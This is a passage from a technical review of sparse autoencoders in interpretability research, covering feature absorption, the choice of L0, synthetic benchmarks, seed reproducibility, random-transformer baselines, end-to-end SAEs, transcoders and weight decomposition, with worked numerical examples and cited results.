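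Peng and colleagues found what looks like absorption in SAEs trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to inputs beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs, while a separate latent responded to 87% of them. The separate latent's direction contained a substantial share of the general "a" direction.

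### Training that stops too early

Absorption lowers the training loss, but an SAE can also end up with mixed latents that raise it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features at right angles and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first latent responds to both features, and its decoder column is (0.5, 0.5). The second never turns on. The total squared error is 1, but giving each feature its own latent would reduce it to 0. Changing only the decoder can't reduce the error, and neither can changing only the encoder, unless the change affects which features turn on which latent.

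Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They prove that when features are extremely rare, one exists for every division of the features among the latents, provided that an encoder can produce the division and that some latent gets more than one feature. For instance, if one latent covers all the breeds of dog, some breed can move to its own latent while the rest stay together. This arrangement resembles absorption. But the theorem treats "dog" as just the set of breeds, with no direction of its own, so it shows that training could stop at this arrangement but doesn't explain why it would tend to.

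Gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, so it won't necessarily get stuck at a partial minimum. In the two-feature example, the first latent can turn gradually towards one feature while the error stays at exactly 1. It would then respond only to that feature, but the second latent would still have to become active to represent the other. A common remedy is to restart latents that never become active. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, its final loss was lower. This fits their explanation, but extra working latents would probably lower the loss anyway.

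They also tested SAEs with 16,000 latents on 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active on about 1% of inputs. A TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, judged by its encoder weights. Fixing some latents near known true directions raised this to 88%. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, but they had more than 1,500 active latents per input when about 10 features were present, so this was hardly a fair test of sparse versions. The TopK SAE also had far more active latents (about 54) than active features, and that excess can itself cause mixing.

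### Choosing the wrong number of active latents

If L0 is below the number of features that are really active, correlated features get mixed together, so L0 isn't a free choice between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, though researchers often treat it as one. Suppose features A and B point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Of every ten inputs, five contain only A, four contain both and one contains only B. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can't represent both features at once. With the true directions, it makes a squared error of 1 on each of the four inputs that contain both, for a total of 4.

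If the second latent instead points along (0.66, 0.75), it can rebuild the mixed inputs almost perfectly. It does worse on the one input that contains only B, but the total error falls to 0.47. The SAE therefore learns a direction whose cosine similarity with B is only 0.75. With k = 2, the true directions rebuild all ten inputs exactly, but A and the tilted direction can't exactly rebuild the input with only B, because that would require subtracting A and the latents can't be negative.

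Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect with five features, an average of two of which were active at a time. The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the true feature directions but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, these latents gained negative components instead. They also prove that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

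In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0. Researchers who compared SAEs by their reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Training at an L0 of 5 distorted every latent, while training at an L0 of 18 left many correct. Training recovered when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11, but did not fully recover when L0 started too low.

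Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns, which was lowest at the true L0 in their artificial data. In layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at detecting labelled concepts. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be mixtures. The estimate is rough, because for Gemma the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

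### Tests with known features

Rare features are hard to recover even when they are independent. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, TopK recovered nearly all of the 3,200 directions when they were equally common. The other three versions tested, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. Matryoshka trains nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups must also reconstruct the input on their own.

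Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. Another possible explanation comes from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. When true directions overlap, evidence for one feature may come from another. They prove that an encoder then can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present from a single weighted sum of the input. Their result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not to TopK, where each latent competes directly with all the others. It is only a guess that this competition explains TopK's success.

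Korznikov and colleagues then made the feature frequencies uneven. The most common features could appear in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, while an average of 20 were still active. All four versions explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Common features account for most of what is active on any input. With this distribution, the most common 43% of features make up about 99% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 8% make up about 55%. If the SAEs recovered exactly the most common features, TopK would have the right direction for nearly everything active on a typical input, and the other versions for only a little over half. For someone looking for a rare feature, though, the 43% is the relevant number.

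The test also has unusually few dimensions for its features. Guo and colleagues estimate that a layer needs a width of E log(n/E), which is about 100 here, ignoring the unknown constant, and the data have exactly 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* has more room, with 768 dimensions where the same formula gives about 210. It has 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Their frequencies are uneven, and some are correlated. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at once.

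They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. A perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka SAEs did best, at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was available in the activations. Raising L0 helped latents detect more occurrences but produced more false alarms.

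Matryoshka SAEs reached this score despite relatively poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while their latents became less accurate, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

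Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE architectures and training are the bottleneck, since the features in the benchmark really are directions. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately, so some mixing is to be expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but argue that SAEs for language models are always too small as well, so a good method has to recover some features cleanly anyway.

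Vafaii and colleagues removed the shortage of latents by giving each SAE 16,384. They compared the usual SAE versions with their own method, BeFOND, which has no encoder. It adjusts all the latents for an input over several steps, making a latent less active when another already accounts for its evidence. BeFOND matched the true directions better than every SAE version they tested. It was also the best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features, so choosing latents step by step doesn't have to lead to the overfitting seen with Matching Pursuit.

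BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to compensate for differences in how often features are active. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature contributes to the average gradient only when it is active so, all else equal, a feature active on one input in 1,000 learns 100 times more slowly than one active on one input in 10. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the rescaling gives every feature the same learning rate if the inferred activity has the same statistics as the model's prior. On Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, BeFOND's advantage was smaller. With 524,288 latents, the best single latent identified labelled concepts with 78.9% accuracy on average, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka.

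### Whether different SAEs agree

When a model's true features are unknown, researchers can still check whether separately trained SAEs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with different random seeds learn substantially different features. If each SAE recovered the model's full set of features, the seed shouldn't change which features it learns.

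Any such comparison needs a baseline, because in a large random dictionary some column will resemble any given direction. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest match typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs with random dictionaries for this reason. When computing time was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training increased this similarity.

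Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappeared across seeds were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The other features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, however, they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Two runs could thus find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions, as in the earlier example where every point mixes two atoms. Seed instability is then partly a failure of identifiability rather than noise.

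The theorem by Peng and colleagues on dictionaries that are too small suggests a more optimistic explanation. If it is right, SAEs should share the most common features and differ in the rest, and larger SAEs should share more features. Peng and colleagues tested SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and found that common features were more likely to persist across sizes and datasets. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added more specific ones. One wouldn't expect this if larger SAEs just divided the data more finely. By contrast, the groups found by k-means, a standard clustering method, became steadily narrower.

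These results don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. Even when about 70% of a small SAE's latents have matches in larger ones, the rest don't, and the theory predicts that rarer features will be less stable. The models also differ, since Peng and colleagues studied the final vectors of text-embedding models rather than layers inside a language model.

The theorem also extends to nested features, where each parent has two children and exactly one of them is active whenever the parent is. For each common parent, a large enough SAE with nearly optimal error has a latent that turns on with the parent and one that turns on with each child. The theorem guarantees when these latents are active, but not their directions. For example, if collie is a child of dog, one can subtract some of the dog direction from the collie column and raise the dog latent to compensate, and both latents will still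 turn on for the same inputs.

This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that nested latents are never optimal. The results differ partly because Peng and colleagues assume that the parent feature, dog, can be extremely faint even when the collie feature is strong. Moving part of the dog direction into the collie column would then require a negative dog latent on some inputs. If the dog feature always has a minimum strength, part of its direction can be moved, and this absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues' theorem also limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Experiments are needed to determine which assumption fits language models better.

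Peng and colleagues tested SAEs on labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. Detection, averaged over each level of a hierarchy, was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases, such as inputs beginning with "a", the parent feature became harder to detect as the SAE grew and then easier again. This looks like absorption that disappears with size. However, they had also raised k from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest, and the dip vanished when they used the larger k throughout. The dip may therefore have been caused by too low an L0 rather than too few latents.

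Peng and colleagues describe the mixed directions in small SAEs as "molecules" that larger SAEs separate into atoms. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded both to mathematical transforms and to the Transformers film franchise. The largest SAE had a separate latent for each. Because the analysis used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true features, it can't show that those latents are free of mixing.

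It is also unclear whether larger SAEs would keep improving. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that splitting can eventually stop when the dictionary is very wide, but the resulting latents group the data along rays from the origin. A frequent combination of features could then have its own latent. The theorem by Peng and colleagues requires any small set of columns to be far from linearly dependent, which excludes such a dictionary if it also contains the separate features. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this requirement.

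### How much data reproducible features need

SAEs usually train on hundreds of millions or billions of activation vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but the learned features were not close to that SAE's features.

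For Gemma-2-2B, they matched latents one to one and counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU | Shared features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK latents had an average decoder similarity of 0.45 to their matches in the large run, far above the 0.1 or so expected for random directions in a space of this size. But latents matched at this strength can respond to quite different inputs. In one example from the ReLU SAEs, the smaller run's latent responded to medical terms, while its match responded to mathematical expressions and code.

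Even the higher figures may overstate how reproducible the features are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds could agree less.

More data won't necessarily correct an SAE's features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features from a reduced dataset approach those from the full one only if the training objective has a unique best set of features and training finds it. Even then, an SAE with unlimited data could learn the same wrong directions every time, because absorption and the mixing caused by a low L0 improve the objective. In line with this, their measure of absorption didn't improve consistently with more data, and SAEs trained on less data often scored better.

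### Features that form curves

Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) showing that language models represent some concepts as circles. For instance, a network might place the days of the week around a circle in a plane, with neighbouring days close together. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

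An SAE that can activate two latents at once can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, using four latents that point along the positive and negative axes. If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE has to approximate the circle with many directions. Seven evenly spaced latents would leave about 6% of the squared length unexplained on average, and 70 would leave less than 0.1%. A larger SAE can therefore keep dividing the circle among more latents, each covering a smaller part.

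None of these latents is the true feature, and no number of them is the correct one. Two runs could also place their latents at different points around the circle but span the same plane. This would look like the reproducible subspaces Gerasimov and colleagues found, although ordinary features that always occur in mixtures could produce the same pattern.

The synthetic tests above contain only single directions, so they can't show how well SAEs handle curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add manifolds to their benchmark but expect evaluation to be difficult. Cosine similarity with a true direction can't be used to score the recovery of a curve. A better test might check whether a group of latents spans the right subspace and whether their values together identify the point on the curve.

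## Do the latents describe what the network computes?

Even an SAE that recovered every direction in a layer's activations might include some that don't affect the network's output. In the neuron theorems, the task loss shapes the weights, so an atom that doesn't affect the label gets almost no gradient. SAEs are instead trained to reconstruct the activations, regardless of how later layers use them.

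### Which direction a small sparse autoencoder keeps

Suppose a layer consists of two numbers. The link number is 10 when the input contains a web link and 0 otherwise. The negation number is 1 when the input contains a negation and 0 otherwise. Links and negations each appear in a tenth of inputs, independently of each other. Later layers don't use the link number, and they output "yes" whenever the negation number is above 0.5.

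A number that equals s with probability p and is otherwise 0 has variance s²p(1 − p). This is 9 for the link number and 0.09 for the negation number. An SAE with a single latent can represent only one of them well.

| Direction of the latent | Variance explained | The network's answers when it runs on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| link, (1, 0) | 99% | always "no" |
| negation, (0, 1) | 1% | all correct |

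Training determines the link direction. The SAE scores almost perfectly on the usual metric, but the network can no longer do its task with the reconstructed activations.

A second latent doesn't always help. If we ignore the biases, an L1 SAE sets the latent's value f for a feature of strength s by minimising (s − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 3, the link latent is 8.5 and the negation latent is always zero.

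Real networks may seldom be this extreme, because training on the task also shaped their activations, and using most of a layer's variance for something that doesn't affect the output would help little with the task. We would need experiments to find out how often such cases occur.

### The dense mixture on clean inputs

The dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li found raise a similar problem, because they determine how the network behaves under attack but barely affect its activations on clean inputs.

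In the running example, with 10,000 atoms and about 28 active at a time, a neuron whose atom is present has an activity of about 0.1. The mixture typically changes this by 0.003, and the square of that change is about 0.1% of the squared activity. An SAE could therefore omit the mixture and still explain about 99.9% of the variance. SAEs on language models usually leave far more than 0.1% unexplained, so training one on clean activations does almost nothing to make it represent the mixture.

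Under the attack described earlier, the mixture moves each active neuron by about 0.052. Some neurons rise from 0.10 to 0.15 and others fall to 0.05, and together these changes can reverse the label. An SAE could pass the changes on to later layers, because they are only changes in the neurons' values. But its latents would show the same 28 atoms as before, some stronger and some weaker. A reader couldn't tell from them that the cause was a tiny shift spread over all 10,000 atoms.

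Training the SAE on attacked inputs as well might not fix this. The shift affects whichever neurons are active, so it doesn't correspond to any single direction in activation space. The mixture is easy to see only in the neurons' incoming weights. All of this is an inference from Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, not an experimental result.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Apollo Research, 2025) makes a general argument of this kind. It distinguishes features of the activations, which give the most compact description of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of the network's whole computation. It argues that methods that look at one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

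Data contain many more regularities than a network can learn to use, so an SAE's latents may describe structure that the network ignores. Suppose a network's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. Its activations will still trace out a curve, and an SAE may use many latents to represent it. Even if the network uses the curve, it may divide the curve into 100 directions while the SAE finds 500.

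Optimising for sparsity can also select the wrong units. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active when a single object appears. Separate latents for colour and shape would need two active. But if an input contains three colours and three shapes in every combination, the separate latents are sparser, with six active instead of nine. In either case, the sparser set of latents may not match the units the network uses.

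A network can also produce by-products on the way to a result. For example, suppose two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the next layer adds them to get |x|. Only one neuron is on at a time, so an SAE learns one latent for each. But the next layer uses only the direction halfway between them, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each latent. The Apollo researchers' version uses ten neurons to approximate x². The useful direction is easy to find in that version's outgoing weights, but it would be much harder to find in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The latents might still look interpretable, because each would respond mostly to inputs for one function.

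Some readers replied that researchers can check afterwards whether a latent matters by changing it and watching the output. This test does give evidence that the network uses the latent. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) recounts Cunningham and colleagues' finding that a language model's output was more sensitive to changes along SAE directions than along principal components. But the test can't confirm that the latent is the right unit, because changes along a direction merely close to one the network uses will also affect the output.

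Another reader defended the latents even when they divide things differently from the network. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", one can add up their effects to get the effect of red. The reply was that one could say the same of the neurons. They describe the activations with no error, and every feature is some combination of them, so the whole task is finding the right combinations. The reader answered that a list of readable concepts is much more useful than a list of neurons. That seems right for someone who wants to know which concepts a layer carries, but such a list helps less with understanding how the network reaches its answer or predicting what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. The Apollo researchers agreed that their argument isn't decisive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

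*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how large the difference can be in a small network that forecast implied volatility, the size of future price movements that option prices suggest. SAEs trained with different seeds consistently found five groups of concepts. Changing the latents affected the forecast more than changing randomly chosen latents for only one group, which concerned how an option's strike price relates to the market price. Its effect was about 4.5 times the random level. Simple regressions on the latents could predict four other quantities, explaining 27% to 49% of their variance, but the latents for the other groups had no more effect on their own than random ones, though one of those groups did matter in combination with the strike-price group.

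Tests that don't measure the network's output can't detect this difference. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 very active latents from the language model Pythia-70M for information about whether film reviews were positive. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%, 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar describes these as genuine computational features. However, the test compares the latents only with human labels, so it shows that they carry information about sentiment but not whether the model uses it.

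### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any structure in its activations must come from the text or the architecture. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs fitted to random transformers with SAEs fitted to trained ones.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some random versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so a token got a different vector each time it appeared.

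As in O'Neill and colleagues' test, a language model explained each latent and then used the explanation to judge which words activated it. In many settings, SAEs had similar scores on random and trained transformers, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was often similar as well. The scores separated random from trained models better at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for one-layer models.

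The latents of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, one latent in the twelfth layer of a random model responded to the word "small". Such latents are easy to explain, so they score well. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

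The SAEs trained on random transformers may have found real features of the text. Even a random linear map turns sparse sums of fixed directions into sparse sums of new directions, as with the compressed photographs in Hillar and Sommer's example. A random network can therefore carry features from layer to layer, and an SAE can recover them, even though the network never learned to use them.

Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments which suggest that some of the sparsity may not come from the data. They passed artificial data through small random networks and trained SAEs on the outputs. The outputs were only slightly easier to encode sparsely when the inputs were sparse sums of features than when the inputs were Gaussian noise. So an SAE's success at reconstructing activations from a few latents is weak evidence that the activations are sums of meaningful features.

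Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, which can't distinguish learned features from properties of the text that any network would pass on. They don't conclude that SAEs on trained models fail.

### Random directions on the standard tests

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

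- In the frozen decoder version, mentioned earlier, the decoder columns stay at random directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each column can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and the decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best restricted versions came close to ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model makes predictions from its descriptions of the latents. The probing score measures how accurately the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as sentiment or language. Causal editing is the earlier test of targeted changes to the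 model's factual answers.

These headline figures come from different restricted versions, and no version matched the ordinary SAE on everything. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama-3-8B: explained variance | Llama-3-8B: probing | Llama-3-8B: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
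| ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Ordinary SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing, and 20 of 30 of editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. So the tests show some benefit from learning the directions, though it is often small.

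The editing results for Llama provide little evidence about either kind of SAE. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen version explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE of the same type.

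It is also unclear how random the soft-frozen columns are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any column can reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a column can move partway towards a feature. Even one that starts at right angles to the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the restriction reduces how far a column can move.

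| Required similarity to the random start | Highest possible similarity to a feature at right angles to the start | Editing score on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.562 |

The scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so only the last drop is clear. Columns that can move only slightly towards a feature score nearly as well as columns that can move freely, while those that can't move at all score noticeably worse.

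The interpretability and probing tests don't use the decoder columns. They depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is trained in both decoder baselines. A latent could therefore detect a concept reliably even if its decoder column points in a random direction, so high scores on these tests are compatible with a complete failure of latent recovery, as measured by decoder columns. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary SAEs fail in this way. Their columns may be much closer to the true features than the frozen ones are, and the difference would barely affect the scores. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

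### Training on the output

An obvious remedy is to make the network's output part of the objective. Braun and colleagues insert the SAE's reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers, and minimise

D(ŷ, y) + λS(f).

Here y is the network's usual prediction for the next token, ŷ is its prediction from the reconstruction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the earlier example, this end-to-end SAE would keep the negation direction rather than the link direction, because losing the link direction does not increase the divergence.

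The network might still reach the same output by using later layers in ways it normally doesn't. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an added penalty for changing the activations of later layers. They compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss (normally 3.14) |
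|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| end-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the others. The version with later layers scored no worse on automated interpretability, but end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

Braun and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the link direction. In layer 10, one cluster contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and 2 from the end-to-end SAE with later layers, all pointing away from the direction of greatest variance in the activations. Replacing the component along that direction with its value from another input, at every position except the first, changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. Doing the same for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions had a larger effect. The standard SAE had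 used hundreds of latents partly to track something that hardly affected the model's output. They made up under 2% of its 33,000 latents in use, so the example doesn't show that most latents are wasted.

Braun and colleagues support their method with experiments, not a recovery theorem. A small calculation suggests why one would be difficult to prove. Suppose an earlier layer writes a feature along (0.6, 0.8), and later layers read only the second entry. A standard SAE learns the column (0.6, 0.8). An end-to-end SAE with an L1 penalty and columns of length 1 has a lower loss with (0, 1), because that column produces the same output with a latent value of 0.8 instead of 1. In a TopK version, all columns with a positive second entry give the same loss. A theorem would first have to specify whether the true feature is the direction the network writes or the direction it reads.

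This freedom to match the output in many ways may explain why purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed. Standard SAEs and those with the penalty on later layers were more consistent.

### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, using a few active latents in between. Its latents therefore describe a step of the computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe the activations at one point. This removes some by-products. In the |x| example, a transcoder only has to predict the sum of the two neurons, so it never needs to represent their difference.

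But a transcoder still treats all of a layer's output as equally important. If the link and negation numbers were the outputs of a layer, a small transcoder would keep the link number, just as an SAE does. One reader of the Apollo essay gave the example of a layer that rotates a plane in which the data fall on a curve. A transcoder would divide the curve into many latents, even though the rotation does not depend on the curve. The Apollo researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders share this problem and the one with colours and shapes.

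Part of the recovery theory carries over to transcoders. Suppose a layer's outputs are sparse sums of fixed directions that satisfy Hillar and Sommer's conditions. If a transcoder has the right number of latents and predicts every output exactly with few enough of them, its decoder columns must be those directions, because their theorem applies no matter how the dictionary is found. But the theorem doesn't cover the transcoder's encoder or whether later layers use the outputs. There doesn't seem to be a theorem showing that transcoder training finds the right directions.

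### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart the network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece reads one direction, V_c, from the matrix's input and writes one direction, U_c, to its output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

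A helper network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a number between its estimated importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It chooses some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most. A separate penalty keeps the importance values low. In the earlier example, the weights that produce the link number would have zero importance, because one could remove them on any input.

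The search for damaging combinations prevents us from dismissing pieces whose large effects cancel each other out. Removing two such pieces together would change nothing, so both would look unimportant in a weaker test, but removing either one alone would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces but no remainder, 2.84 with random reductions, and between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, with only the pieces rated important. The original model had reached that last range after 8% to 12% of its training. Gao and colleagues reported a figure of 10% for an SAE that replaced just one layer of GPT-4, although the two models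 are too different for an exact comparison.

The decomposition was not robust to a search for damaging ways to reduce the pieces rated unimportant. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. This shows that many of these pieces can still matter in some combinations, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

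They also replaced all four layers of neurons with transcoders. When they trained each method in its usual way, the weight decomposition damaged the model less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity, for all three ways of counting sparsity. It was no longer consistently better when they trained and tested both methods on the same objectives. However, the transcoders tended to overfit to whichever objective they were trained on, and the weight decomposition did not.

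This method may not solve the problem of dense mixtures, even though it looks at the weights. It searches for damaging changes to the pieces, but only on ordinary text. Removing the mixture from Allen-Zhu and Li's network would have little effect on clean inputs, so the method could rate it unimportant. The pieces and the remainder must add up to the original weights, so the mixture would still be somewhere in the sum, which an SAE doesn't guarantee.

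Earlier versions of the method found known mechanisms in toy models, but no recovery theorem appears to cover it. Its basic requirements don't always determine a unique answer. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 separate circuits in eight groups of eight, where only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits in each group add up to a single piece of the allowed form. That piece is important exactly when one of its circuits is, so splitting it into circuits wouldn't lower the penalty on importance. The researchers therefore added a penalty on pieces that are important too often, though they aren't confident it is the best choice.

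## Do results for two-layer networks carry over to deep ones?

Allen-Zhu and Li's alignment theorem covers two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer and an output layer. Several steps of its proof fail if we extend it to the middle layers of transformers by treating one layer's output as the next layer's data and applying the theorem again.

### Why we can't just repeat the proof

The proof requires the atoms to occur independently. Even if they are independent in the data, one layer can make its output features dependent. Suppose features A and B each appear independently in 1% of inputs, and a layer adds a feature C that is active only when both are present. Every input with C also has A and B. This dependence violates H3, the low co-occurrence condition for SAEs, and changes what later neurons learn.

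If C were independent of A, A would be present in only 1% of the inputs that activate a neuron responding to C, and the neuron's weights would gain little of A. But A and B are present every time, so gradient descent moves the weights along A + B + C. If the three directions are at right angles and equally strong, the neuron's cosine similarity with C is only 0.58. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so they don't cancel when training averages over many inputs, the way coefficients of opposite signs in the original data tend to.

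The dictionary also changes during training, because a later layer's atoms are patterns of activity in earlier layers, whose weights are changing too. The proof relies on a neuron keeping a small initial lead, which was about 0.01σ₀ in the earlier example. Rotating an atom by 0.6° typically changes its inner product with the neuron by that much. The argument might still hold if the earlier layers stopped changing before the later neurons specialised, but in practice all the layers train together.

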